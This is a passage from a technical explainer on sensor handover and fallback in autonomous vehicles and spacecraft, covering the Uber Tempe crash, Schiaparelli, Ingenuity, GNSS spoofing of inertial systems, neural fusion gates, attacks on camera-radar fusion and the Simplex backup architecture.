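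Differences between coordinate frames cause simpler errors. If the camera sits behind the windscreen and the radar is in the bumper 2 m further forward, a car 20 m from the camera is only 18 m from the radar. Software that switches from camera to radar and copies the camera's distance without converting it overestimates the gap by 2 m.

Object histories matter most for people who cross the road. Radar measures speed along its line of sight, so it measures almost no speed for a pedestrian who crosses at a right angle, and the software has to calculate her sideways speed from successive positions. If each position has an error of 0.3 m, two positions 0.1 seconds apart give a speed with an error of 4.2 m/s, about three times walking pace. Two positions a second apart reduce the error to 0.4 m/s. A tracker without a history therefore needs up to a second to distinguish a walking pedestrian from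 a standing one, and a tracker that keeps losing the history may never do so.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 45 mph (20 m/s), with an operator in the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

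| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object (lidar) | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
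| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Fully in the car's path |

At 5.2 seconds, lidar took over the classification from radar. The radar had estimated the pedestrian's speed, but the software now treated her as a new object with no history or known velocity. From then on, it discarded her history every time it changed her classification.

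Whenever a classification lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software built up a short history again and predicted movement, but in the wrong direction. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Keeping the history might therefore not have been enough to predict the movement correctly.

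The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent and that avoiding it would require harder braking than its limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, which was Uber's persistence check against false alarms, to check the hazard and look for another path, or to let the operator take over. The car did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake at its maximum only if that could still prevent the collision. Maximum braking could not, so the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow gradually. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

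A rough calculation suggests that the earlier errors mattered more than the delay. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. If braking had started 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 m away, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. From 20 m/s, however, the same limits allow a full stop in about 42 m, so a correct prediction as late as 2.2 seconds before impact would have been early enough.

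After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Because the simulation included all the changes, it does not show how much keeping the history contributed.

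The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Her phone distracted her throughout the trip, and a television show was streaming on her account the whole time. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

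The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and not doing enough to counter the loss of attention that comes with supervising automation. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. It had no dedicated safety manager, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever reviewed video of this operator. The NTSB listed two further factors, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

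Uber also disabled a possible backup, the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, whenever its own system was on. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for which system's commands took priority. They solved both problems after the crash.

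### Keeping the command continuous

Controllers also carry a history. A common type, the *proportional-integral controller*, calculates its command as

u = K_p e + I

where *u* is the command, *e* is the error (for example, the target speed minus the actual speed) and K_p is a fixed gain. *I*, the integrator, is a running total that grows while the error is positive and shrinks while it is negative. It learns what the vehicle needs to hold its speed on a hill or with a heavy load.

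Suppose the van climbs a long hill at exactly its target speed of 20 m/s with 40% throttle. The error is zero, so all of the 40% comes from the integrator. If a backup controller with the same target takes over and its integrator starts at zero, the throttle drops from 40% to zero in a single step. The van slows down, and the new controller restores the throttle only as the error builds up.

To avoid the jump, the designer requires the new controller's first command to equal the old controller's last one, u_previous. That means K_p e + I = u_previous, so the new integrator should start at

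I = u_previous − K_p e

This is called *bumpless transfer*. Suppose the cautious controller has a lower target of 15 m/s and a gain of 4% throttle per m/s. The error is −5 m/s, so the proportional term K_p e is −20%. The integrator starts at 40 + 20 = 60%, which makes the first command −20 + 60 = 40%, the same as before. If the integrator changes by 2% a second for each m/s of error, it falls by 10% a second and the throttle closes smoothly. If the integrator had started at zero, the first command would have been −20%, which means braking.

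The value of u_previous must be the command the vehicle actually carried out. If the old controller commanded 130% throttle and the engine delivered 100%, the new controller should start from 100%. A standby controller needs the same reset, because its integrator keeps adding up errors it cannot correct. An error of 0.5 m/s lasting a minute would add 60% throttle at the rate above.

Bumpless transfer also preserves a wrong command. If the old controller has opened the throttle fully because of a false speed reading, the formula makes the new controller start at full throttle too. An emergency stop should skip the formula because it has to change the command suddenly.

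### Dead reckoning and the returning signal

A position estimate gets worse without outside corrections, even if the software transfers it perfectly. Suppose the van loses satellite positioning in a tunnel and continues on its accelerometers alone. The software adds up acceleration to get velocity, and adds up velocity to get position. If an accelerometer has a constant bias *b*, the velocity error after a time *t* is bt and the position error is

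½bt²

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, causes a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds, 18 m after 60 seconds and 450 m after five minutes.

An error of this size does not require a bad accelerometer. These sensors also respond to gravity, so if the software's estimate of the vertical is off by 0.06 degrees, gravity alone adds a false acceleration of 0.01 m/s². A biased gyroscope is worse because it makes the tilt error grow as well. With a gyroscope bias of 0.01 degrees a second, the position error is only 0.3 m after 10 seconds but 62 m after a minute. (A van can limit the growth with wheel sensors, which measure speed directly.)

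When the van leaves the tunnel after a minute, the satellite receiver gives the correct position, 18 m from the estimate. If the receiver is accurate to 3 m and the designers assumed the estimate would be accurate to 4 m by then, d² = 18²/(4² + 3²) = 13, and the residual test rejects the correct position, much as happened on HAKUTO-R Mission 1. If the designers had allowed for a drift of 18 m, d² would be 0.97 and the reading would pass.

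Accepting the signal moves the estimate by about 17.5 m at once, so the planner must handle a jump of that size without swerving. The velocity estimate is also wrong by 0.6 m/s. If the software resets only the position and the van enters another tunnel, the new estimate will be off by 6.5 m after ten seconds instead of 0.5 m. A Kalman filter can correct both quantities from one position reading because its covariance matrix records that the two errors grew together. A handover that passes on only each quantity's own uncertainty loses this information.

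A spoofing attack can produce the same disagreement. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a method that detects false satellite signals from the difference between satellite and inertial measurements. The method relies on the two agreeing closely when nobody is interfering. After a minute in the tunnel they no longer agree, so a detector that doesn't account for inertial drift may flag the genuine signal as false.

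### Ingenuity's sixth flight

A reading with the wrong timestamp can also look like an error in the estimate. This happened to NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity on 22 May 2021. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, the helicopter estimated its motion with an inertial unit and corrected the estimate with a camera that photographed the ground 30 times a second. For each picture, the software used the timestamp to predict where features such as rocks should appear, compared that with where they actually appeared, and used the difference to correct position, velocity and attitude (orientation).

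About 54 seconds into the Mars helicopter's flight, one picture was lost. The loss was harmless, but every later picture arrived with a wrong timestamp. The software therefore compared each picture with a prediction for a different moment and kept correcting errors that did not exist. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* reports that the navigation algorithm did not detect the timestamp error.

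Neither account gives the size of the timing error. If it was the interval between two pictures, a thirtieth of a second, then at Ingenuity's planned speed of 4 m/s the features would appear about 13 cm from their predicted positions. At a height of 10 m, a tilt rate of 20 degrees a second would shift them by another 12 cm. The controller would respond to these false differences by tilting the helicopter, and each tilt would create new ones.

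Ingenuity swung back and forth, tilting more than 20 degrees and drawing spikes of power, but it landed safely within about 5 m of the intended spot. Grip gives two main reasons for the safe landing. The team had designed the controller to stay stable despite considerable errors, including timing errors. The software also stopped using camera images during the last part of every descent, to keep the motion estimate smooth near the ground. Once that happened on this flight, the helicopter stopped oscillating and levelled out.

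The helicopter therefore recovered by switching to dead reckoning, which was less accurate over long periods but avoided the false corrections. This worked because the landing was short. With an accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², five seconds of dead reckoning add only 12 cm of error. A residual test would probably not have helped, since each false correction may have been small enough to pass. A counter on each picture could have revealed that one was missing, but the software would also have needed to use the counter to assign the correct times.

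### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on 19 October 2016 because the lander's software carried a wrong attitude estimate across a change of sensors. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, summarises the findings of the inquiry board that he chaired. When the parachute opened, the lander swung too fast for its inertial measurement unit to measure. The unit correctly flagged that it was saturated. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was rotating constantly at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth.

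The designers expected the flag to stay set for 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. At 150 degrees a second, 15 milliseconds would add about 2 degrees of error, while a full second would add 150. The actual error reached about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down, although it was soon hanging steadily under its parachute.

The error did no harm until the radar altimeter came on about a minute after the parachute opened. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied it by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a correct distance of 4,000 m would become an altitude of about −3,900 m.

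The software compared the radar with the inertial estimate and detected the mismatch. After the check had failed for more than five seconds, the software used the radar data anyway, because the lander could not land without them. This resembles the time limit suggested for the imaginary lunar lander, but Schiaparelli's software accepted the radar's distance and interpreted it using the false attitude it already had, instead of resetting its whole estimate. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar error.

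Because the estimated altitude was below zero, the software released the parachute and the back shell. It fired the thrusters, then switched them off after three seconds because its estimate of the lander's remaining energy was far below the threshold for landing. The planned burn was 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s (540 km/h).

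Tolker-Nielsen notes that the false attitude was clearly impossible, because an upside-down lander would not have received radar echoes from the ground. The board recommended checks that need no extra sensor to catch impossible altitudes, such as a negative value or a drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. It also thought a landing might still have been possible with the equipment on board, for example by using the radar to estimate the lander's tilt.

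Even if the software had detected that the altitude was impossible, it would have needed another way to estimate attitude or a landing mode that worked without an attitude estimate, and Schiaparelli had neither. The board found several deeper causes, including a parachute model that underestimated the swinging and a failure to test how the inertial unit behaved when saturated. It also judged that if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and the other weaknesses would probably have stayed hidden.

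### False satellite signals in the inertial backup

Inertial navigation is the natural backup when satellite positioning fails, but many vehicles also use satellite positions to correct the inertial estimate. *A switching Kalman filter approach to online mitigation and correction* (2024) warns that a corrupted correction can bias this estimate. Aircraft face this problem because of *spoofing*, in which fake satellite signals make a receiver calculate the wrong position or time. *Jamming*, by contrast, only blocks the real signals.

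Whether spoofing affects the backup depends on how the aircraft combines its sensors. According to Honeywell Aerospace, which makes such systems, a pure inertial system receives no satellite data, so spoofing cannot affect it, but its position typically drifts by 1 to 2 miles an hour. A hybrid system corrects the drift with satellite positions and is much more accurate when the signals are genuine.

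False satellite signals can leave a lasting error in a hybrid system because its filter estimates the sensors' biases as well as the position. Suppose a spoofed position moves away from the true one with a constant acceleration of 0.01 m/s². The filter can attribute the growing difference to an accelerometer bias and start to "correct" for it. After five minutes, the position is wrong by 450 m and the velocity by 3 m/s, although the residuals may have stayed small throughout. If the crew then switches off satellite positioning, the inertial system continues with the errors in position, velocity and estimated bias. A minute later, its position is wrong by about 650 m.

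Aviation authorities and pilots report such after-effects. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide for pilots, whose introduction appears in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), warns that the effects of spoofing can start late and continue after the spoofing ends. Techntrek (2026), a technology site, quotes the guide as warning that spoofing may have lingering effects on the inertial position and the aircraft's clock. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), warns of misleading positions later in the flight, for example during the approach. A separate EASA page lists deviations in the combined inertial and satellite position as a symptom of spoofing.

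An aircraft can also fail to use a working backup because of how it ranks its position sources. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation, explains that some navigation systems give satellite data precedence over inertial and radio positions even when those are valid and accurate. The aircraft then follows the false satellite position even though its inertial system is undamaged. According to the leaflet, the effects of manipulated signals can appear long after the aircraft receives them, possibly on its next flight.

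Contamination is particularly serious when several fallbacks share the inertial system. Slides by Airbus give the fallback order for its aircraft in production: inertial data combined with satellite positions, then inertial data with radio beacons, then inertial data alone. If false satellite data have altered the inertial estimate, moving down this list may not remove the error, depending on whether the aircraft also keeps an estimate from inertial data alone. EASA recommends that when an airline flies into an affected area with a system out of service, the system that replaces it should not rely on satellite signals.

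It is less clear how often spoofing contaminates inertial systems, and by how much. The warnings from the FAA, EASA and the pilots' federation describe the effect but don't include measurements of it for particular aircraft. Honeywell Aerospace disputes part of this account in an article on inertial systems and spoofing, arguing that its hybrid system already has some resilience because spoofed measurements diverge from expected values. It also says crews may blame the inertial system for a discrepancy when its pure position is correct. Honeywell makes these systems and so has an interest in this view, but it is plausible for sudden jumps in position, though a slow drift like the one above is harder to detect.

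A contaminated estimate can also lead a residual test to reject genuine signals after the aircraft has left the affected area, as drift did when the van left the tunnel. This may be one reason EASA warns that satellite navigation may remain unusable for the rest of the flight, though a receiver fault could have the same result.

The most direct protection is to run a purely inertial solution alongside the hybrid one and never correct it with satellite data. After a five-hour flight, the inertial solution may be 5 to 10 miles off, so it cannot replace the hybrid position for an approach, but it can expose a false position that is 50 miles away. Designers can also store the complete state every few minutes and restart from a copy made before the interference. This requires knowing when the interference began, which is hard if the false position moved slowly away from the true one. IFALPA's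 *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) recommends resetting the aircraft's systems after every flight with suspected interference, so that the next flight does not start with corrupted data.

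## Neural networks that shift weight between sensors

A neural network that combines camera and radar data can shift its reliance from one sensor to the other without a definite moment of switching, whereas the van's rule switches when a variable changes from CAMERA to RADAR.

Suppose the van replaces its separate camera and radar software with a single network. One part turns the image into a list of features, f_c, and another turns the radar echoes into a list of the same length, f_r. A *fusion gate*, a small learned component, reads both lists and computes a score for each, a_c and a_r. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the weighted sum of the features feeds the decision:

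w_c = exp(a_c) / (exp(a_c) + exp(a_r)), w_r = 1 − w_c

f = w_c f_c + w_r f_r

On a clear road, scores of 2.0 for the camera and 0.2 for the radar give weights of 86% and 14%. If fog lowers the camera's score to 0.55, the weights become 59% and 41%.

A fusion gate learns its weights during training, which adjusts the gate together with the rest of the network to make the final answers more accurate. Nobody specifies how much a foggy image should count. The interacting-multiple-model filter also blends estimates, but its weights are based on expected errors that a designer wrote down.

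This makes the change hard to test. Engineers can log every switch from CAMERA to RADAR and examine the seconds around it, but a gate produces new weights for every image, and no particular value marks a handover. The weights also don't measure exactly how much the network relies on each sensor, because the size of the features matters too. If the camera's features are ten times as large as the radar's, a camera weight of 10% still contributes slightly more to the sum than a radar weight of 90%.

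A more direct check is to remove an input and see whether the decision changes. In *FUSIONSENSE*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2026) used this check to save energy on drones. They replaced either the colour image or the depth data with zeros and marked that input as unnecessary if the network's decision stayed the same. The check can mislead when sensors overlap. If the camera and the radar both detect the car ahead, removing either one doesn't change the decision, so both look unnecessary.

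### How the weights go wrong

A network often relies too much on the sensor that was easiest to learn from. Once that sensor brings the training errors close to zero, the network gains little from learning to use the other. Between camera and lidar, the easier sensor is usually lidar, because it measures distance directly. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that corrupted lidar data reduced every tested detector's accuracy more than corrupted images did.

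Weights can also change too late. A gate that sets weights from each image alone responds at once, but noise makes its weights jump. Smoothing removes the jumps but adds a delay. Suppose the smoothing has a time constant of one second, and the camera's weight should drop from 86% to 20%. After half a second, the weight is still 60%, and a car at 30 m/s has travelled 15 m.

Even a gate that reacts in time may not help much. *Reliability-Gated Fusion of Consumer Head and Foot IMUs for Lower-Body 3D Pose* (2026) estimated people's leg positions from body-worn motion sensors. Some of its gates closed during bursts of corrupted data and reopened afterwards. But when a gate set only one weight per sensor, varying that weight over time worked no better than keeping it constant. Gates that weighted each channel of a sensor separately did best. On clean data, their average error was about 12 mm lower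 than that of constant weights.

One weight per sensor is also too coarse for driving. *SARFusion* (2026) points out that weather often affects a whole scene, while distance or an obstruction may affect a single object. If low sun blinds the left third of the van's image, a single camera weight either keeps the blinded part or discounts the good two thirds. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) criticizes earlier driving networks for the same reason and argues for a separate reliability signal for each small area.

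Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so corrupted features also stay in the sum, and a fault that makes them unusually large can offset a small weight. Other ways of combining features have similar problems. *ReSMap* (2026), which draws road maps from vehicle cameras and satellite images, notes that convolutional networks process clean and corrupted features with the same filters, and that attention can pass corrupted features along. *ReSMap* instead weights each source at each location by the confidence of that source's prediction. This works only if confidence falls when the prediction is wrong, and in an overconfident network it may not.

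Weights that add up to one also can't express that every sensor is bad. If fog lowers both scores by the same amount, the weights stay at 86% and 14%. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) avoids this by scaling how much information each source contributes. In a simplified version with one quantity and two sensors, the variance of the combined estimate is

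1 / (r_c/σ_c² + r_r/σ_r²)

where σ is a sensor's expected error and *r* its reliability. Take a camera with an expected error of 1 m and a radar with one of 2 m. With both reliabilities at 1, the combined error is 0.9 m. With both at 0.1, it is 2.8 m. The camera's share of the estimate is 80% in both cases, but the larger error gives the van a reason to slow down. The paper proves that a lower reliability can't make the result more certain. It does not assume that the network will lower the reliability of a corrupted sensor, which is a matter for experiments.

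Finally, a network may receive a combination of inputs that it never trained on. Four sensors that can each be healthy, degraded or missing have 81 combinations of states. Training with at most one faulty sensor at a time covers nine of them.

### Removing sensors at random during training

The usual remedy for over-reliance is *modality dropout*, in which developers delete all of one sensor's data from randomly chosen training examples. The network can reduce its errors on those examples only by learning to use the remaining data. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) keeps both camera and lidar data in half of the examples, removes lidar data from a quarter and camera data from the other quarter.

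In driving benchmarks, how well a detector works with only one type of sensor depends heavily on the network. These benchmarks usually measure detection by *mean average precision* (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a network misses objects or reports ones that don't exist. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) compared three detectors on nuScenes. They scored 0.64, 0.56 and 0.58 with lidar alone, and 0.20, 0.01 and 0.35 with cameras alone. The detector that scored 0.01 found almost nothing, even though it still received images from six cameras.

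*MambaFusion* (2026) trained its model with a modality dropout rate of 15%. The model kept 85.2% of its mAP after losing all cameras and 67.3% after losing lidar. The paper describes the system as still functional, with essential safety margins preserved. The score can't support the claim about safety margins, because it does not show whether the missing third consists of distant parked cars or of pedestrians in front of the vehicle.

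A broader test, *MSC-Bench* (2025), applied 16 types of corruption to six object detectors and four networks that draw road maps. Networks that combined camera and lidar performed strongly overall but poorly on incomplete data, and failures that affected both sensors at once were particularly damaging. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) reports that most robustness studies have degraded camera data and given less attention to radar and lidar.

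### A missing sensor and a wrong one

Modality dropout prepares a network for a sensor that sends nothing. The software can detect a silent sensor with a timeout and exclude it. *CLoE* (2026), a method for medical scans, sets the weight of an absent source to exactly zero and computes softmax over the others. A corrupted sensor still delivers data on time, so the software includes it unless another check detects the fault.

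A network can be much more accurate when a faulty input is removed than when it is left in. In *M3F-UAV*, Gao, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a network with modality dropout to choose the best radio beam for a drone from colour images, depth images, lidar and measurements of the radio channel. On simulated data from four city scenarios, the network chose correctly in 89.2% of cases when all inputs were healthy. Adding strong noise to the radio measurements reduced accuracy to 39.7%, but accuracy was 78.3% when a detector identified the fault and removed those measurements. When the colour images were blacked out, accuracy was 53.6% with them included and 81.9% without them.

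The experiment probably overstates what a detector would achieve in practice. The team trained and tested the detector on the same kinds of extreme, artificial failures. Almost all of the accuracies with the detector are also identical to those in a separate test of missing sensors, for which the team appears to have fine-tuned the network without the missing sensor. If the numbers come from the same runs, some of the gain comes from that fine-tuning. The team also never made more than one input fail at a time.

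In research on driving, *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) similarly reports that a network combining a corrupted sensor with a sound one can do worse than the sound sensor alone, with losses of 5 to 16 percentage points in a score for labelling three-dimensional scenes. A design that reduced the weight of unreliable image features lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, compared with about 5 for an existing method.

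### Camera and sonar under water

*Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (Alam, 2026) tests whether a gate learns to rely less on a camera as its images get worse. A remotely operated vehicle recorded objects such as cages, anchors and tyres with a camera and a sonar at the same time, in a test pool in Hainan, China. Alam darkened the images, weakened their colours, added artificial murk and blurred them, at four strengths, but left the sonar data unchanged.

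Alam used two pretrained networks, without retraining them, to turn the images and the sonar data into features. Alam trained one gate on clear images only and another on all five conditions. Neither gate received the level of degradation as an input. Alam compared them with a *fixed fusion*, which joins the two feature lists without weighting them, and with each sensor alone. The table shows accuracy averaged over five types of object (guessing would give 20%) and the average weights of the gate trained on all conditions.

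| Images | Camera only | Sonar only | Fixed fusion | Gate, clear images only | Gate, all conditions | Camera weight | Sonar weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 62.1% | 35.8% | 64.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% | 0.858 | 0.142 |
| Mild | 65.0% | 35.8% | 71.4% | 66.1% | 67.4% | 0.864 | 0.136 |
| Moderate | 61.0% | 35.8% | 61.5% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 0.829 | 0.171 |
| Severe | 49.5% | 35.8% | 51.6% | 50.1% | 64.4% | 0.709 | 0.291 |
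| Extreme | 46.1% | 35.8% | 43.4% | 37.5% | 61.5% | 0.587 | 0.413 |

The gate trained only on clear images did well up to moderate degradation, but its accuracy then collapsed. On the worst images, it was less accurate than the camera alone, even though it also had undamaged sonar data. A developer who had stopped testing at moderate degradation would have chosen this gate as the better one.

The gate trained on all conditions kept nearly all of its accuracy. Its sonar weight dipped slightly under mild degradation but was almost three times as high in extreme conditions as in clear ones. Sonar alone was no more accurate in murky water than in clear water, so its weight rose because the camera had become less useful. Alam warns that the weights are not calibrated estimates of a sensor's reliability and may depend on the type of object or the surroundings. An engineer therefore can't set a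 rule such as "stop when the camera weight falls below 0.6" without first measuring how often the system is wrong at that weight.

The gate raised accuracy from 46.7% to 56.4% in extreme murk and from 61.9% to 71.4% under extreme blur. It didn't improve accuracy when only the colours were weaker, probably because shapes remained visible.

The study's test set was small, and camera-only accuracy was higher on mildly degraded images than on clear ones, so differences of a few points may be chance. The dip in the sonar weight is also tiny. Training on degraded images changed the final classifier as well as the gate, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from better sensor weights. A camera-only classifier trained on the same degraded images would help separate the two effects.

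Alam also gave the networks image sections that already contained the object, whereas a robot has to find the object first. An ordinary camera-based detector found 51% of the objects in clear images and 2% in the worst ones. The gate's 61.5% therefore applies to a step that the robot would rarely reach.

### Attacks on camera–radar fusion

A camera tends to dominate when paired with radar, whose echoes are sparse. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, measured the consequences in five published networks. Two, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate distances. The team altered nuScenes recordings with eight image attacks, including several kinds of blur, and three radar attacks, which falsified distances, removed points or added false ones. They attacked one sensor at a time.

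The table shows how much three of these attacks changed the detectors' mAP, where lower is worse, and the other networks' average distance error, where higher is worse.

| Network | Medium vertical blur in camera | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN | −24% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA | +111% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | +392% | +13% | +3% |
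| DORN | +247% | +17% | +2% |

Some networks' scores without an attack differ between the camera and radar tests, so only the relative changes are comparable. For RC-PDA, the camera column uses the more accurate of two sets of results. Medium blur did nearly as much damage to the detectors as the strongest blur.

The scores may understate the detectors' losses. At full strength, seven of the eight image attacks left RADIANT with almost the same score, between 0.270 and 0.272. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, and nuScenes has six cameras. If the score covers all six, what remains may come from the other five, and the network may have missed nearly every object in front of the car.

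The radar attacks had little effect on the networks, which filter radar points and give doubtful ones little weight. This protects them from false data. But a network that is barely affected by losing 70% of its radar points wasn't using them much, so it also has little to rely on when the camera fails. A buyer couldn't tell this from seeing radar on the car's list of sensors.

Many of the image attacks resemble ordinary faults, such as dust on a lens, so the results matter even when nobody attacks the car. The team applied them all in software. It did not tailor them to each network, so a determined attacker might do more damage. The study also did not test how a car would drive with these errors.

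Zhou and colleagues also propose a failover design, which they have not built or tested. It would estimate the uncertainty of each sensor and compare the two sensors' distances, positions and motion. One possible measure of disagreement is

|d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r)

where *d* is each sensor's distance estimate and σ its uncertainty. Under mild degradation, the system would shift weight gradually. Under severe degradation, it would change to a separate camera-only or mainly radar-based path, if the network has one. With a hard choice between paths, engineers would again have a discrete event to log and test.

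When two sensors disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong, so the team suggests comparing both with a forecast based on earlier data. That forecast can also be wrong, as the altitude estimate was on HAKUTO-R Mission 1. The team also recommends testing such designs on types of damage absent from training and measuring whether the system relies less on the bad sensor.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

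Some developers would rather avoid sensor fusion because it can fail in so many ways. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended switching off radar in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), and that cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution because people drive with eyes and biological neural networks. His first point reflects a real difficulty. When radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on, and a wrong choice can make the car brake for nothing or fail to brake at all.

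Jalopnik's reporter argues the opposite, that radar can detect obstacles that fog or glare hides from a camera, so a car without radar has nothing to fall back on when its cameras fail. Teslas built since the change have no radar, so a recall could not turn it back on. The reporter also claims that poor visibility has little effect on lidar, which understates the effect of fog.

The measurements support Musk's premise more than his conclusion. An extra sensor can make a system worse, and noisy radio measurements cut the drone network's accuracy by more than half. But removing the bad input restored most of that accuracy, and the input was useful whenever it was working properly. Leaving the sensor out permanently avoids the conflict but also loses the benefit. The comparison with human eyes doesn't settle whether to leave it out, since people crash in fog too and a car need not have the same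 limits.

A second sensor serves as a fallback only if the network has learned to work with that sensor alone. MambaFusion kept most of its detection score without cameras, but it had lidar, and its developers had trained it to cope with losing the cameras. Zhou and colleagues' five networks did badly when the camera image was blurred, even though they also had radar.

NHTSA found that a camera-only Tesla system failed to recognise or report that it was impaired in several crashes. Radar would have prevented those crashes only if it had detected the obstacle and the software had acted on it, which the findings do not establish. To find out whether radar helps, researchers would need to compare cars with the same cameras and training effort, with and without radar, in the same fog and glare, and count both missed obstacles and unnecessary braking.

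## Backup controllers, reduced operation and safe stops

A working second sensor is of little use without a controller that can drive using its data. When fog leaves the delivery van with only radar, its normal planner may keep proposing manoeuvres that need a camera. Designers therefore often add a simpler backup controller that can slow or stop the van. The backup has to take over while there is still enough room to do this.

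### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for such a backup, the *Simplex architecture*, has two controllers and a decision module. The primary controller performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. In the van, it could be a neural network that plans the path. The backup controller might only keep the van in its lane and brake, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it meets its safety requirements. The decision module checks each command from the primary controller and either passes it on or gives control to the backup.

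According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used this design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. It suits neural networks because the safety proof covers only the backup and the decision module. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that this proof gets no harder when the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it after an update. They also warn that the design does not replace reasonable confidence in the primary controller. For example, a van with a poor planner might avoid every collision but still stop repeatedly.

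The proof depends on *recoverable states*, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as those from which the backup can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. It isn't enough to be within the limits now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. Because the decision module checks only at intervals, every state the vehicle could reach before the next check must be recoverable:

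```
every 0.1 s:
    predict the state at the next check under the primary's command
    if the backup could still recover from there:  use the primary's command
    else:                                          use the backup's command
```

Suppose the van drives at 20 m/s and its backup brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. Its stopping distance at speed *v* is

v × 0.5 + v² / (2 × 5)

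which is 10 + 40 = 50 m. A stationary lorry is 52 m ahead, so the van can still stop. The primary controller now asks to accelerate at 2 m/s². By the next check, the lorry would be 50.0 m away and the van would be moving at 20.2 m/s, which needs 50.9 m. The decision module must therefore reject the command and brake now. If it checked only the present state, it would approve the acceleration and discover a tenth of a second later that the backup could no longer stop in time.

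A simpler method is to add a fixed margin to the limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common way to calculate this margin from the fastest rate at which the state can change and the time between checks. In the 0.1 seconds between checks, the van covers 2 m, and accelerating adds 0.9 m to its stopping distance, so it should switch to the backup whenever the lorry is less than 52.9 m away. If the decision module ran only once a second, the margin would need to be about ten times as large.

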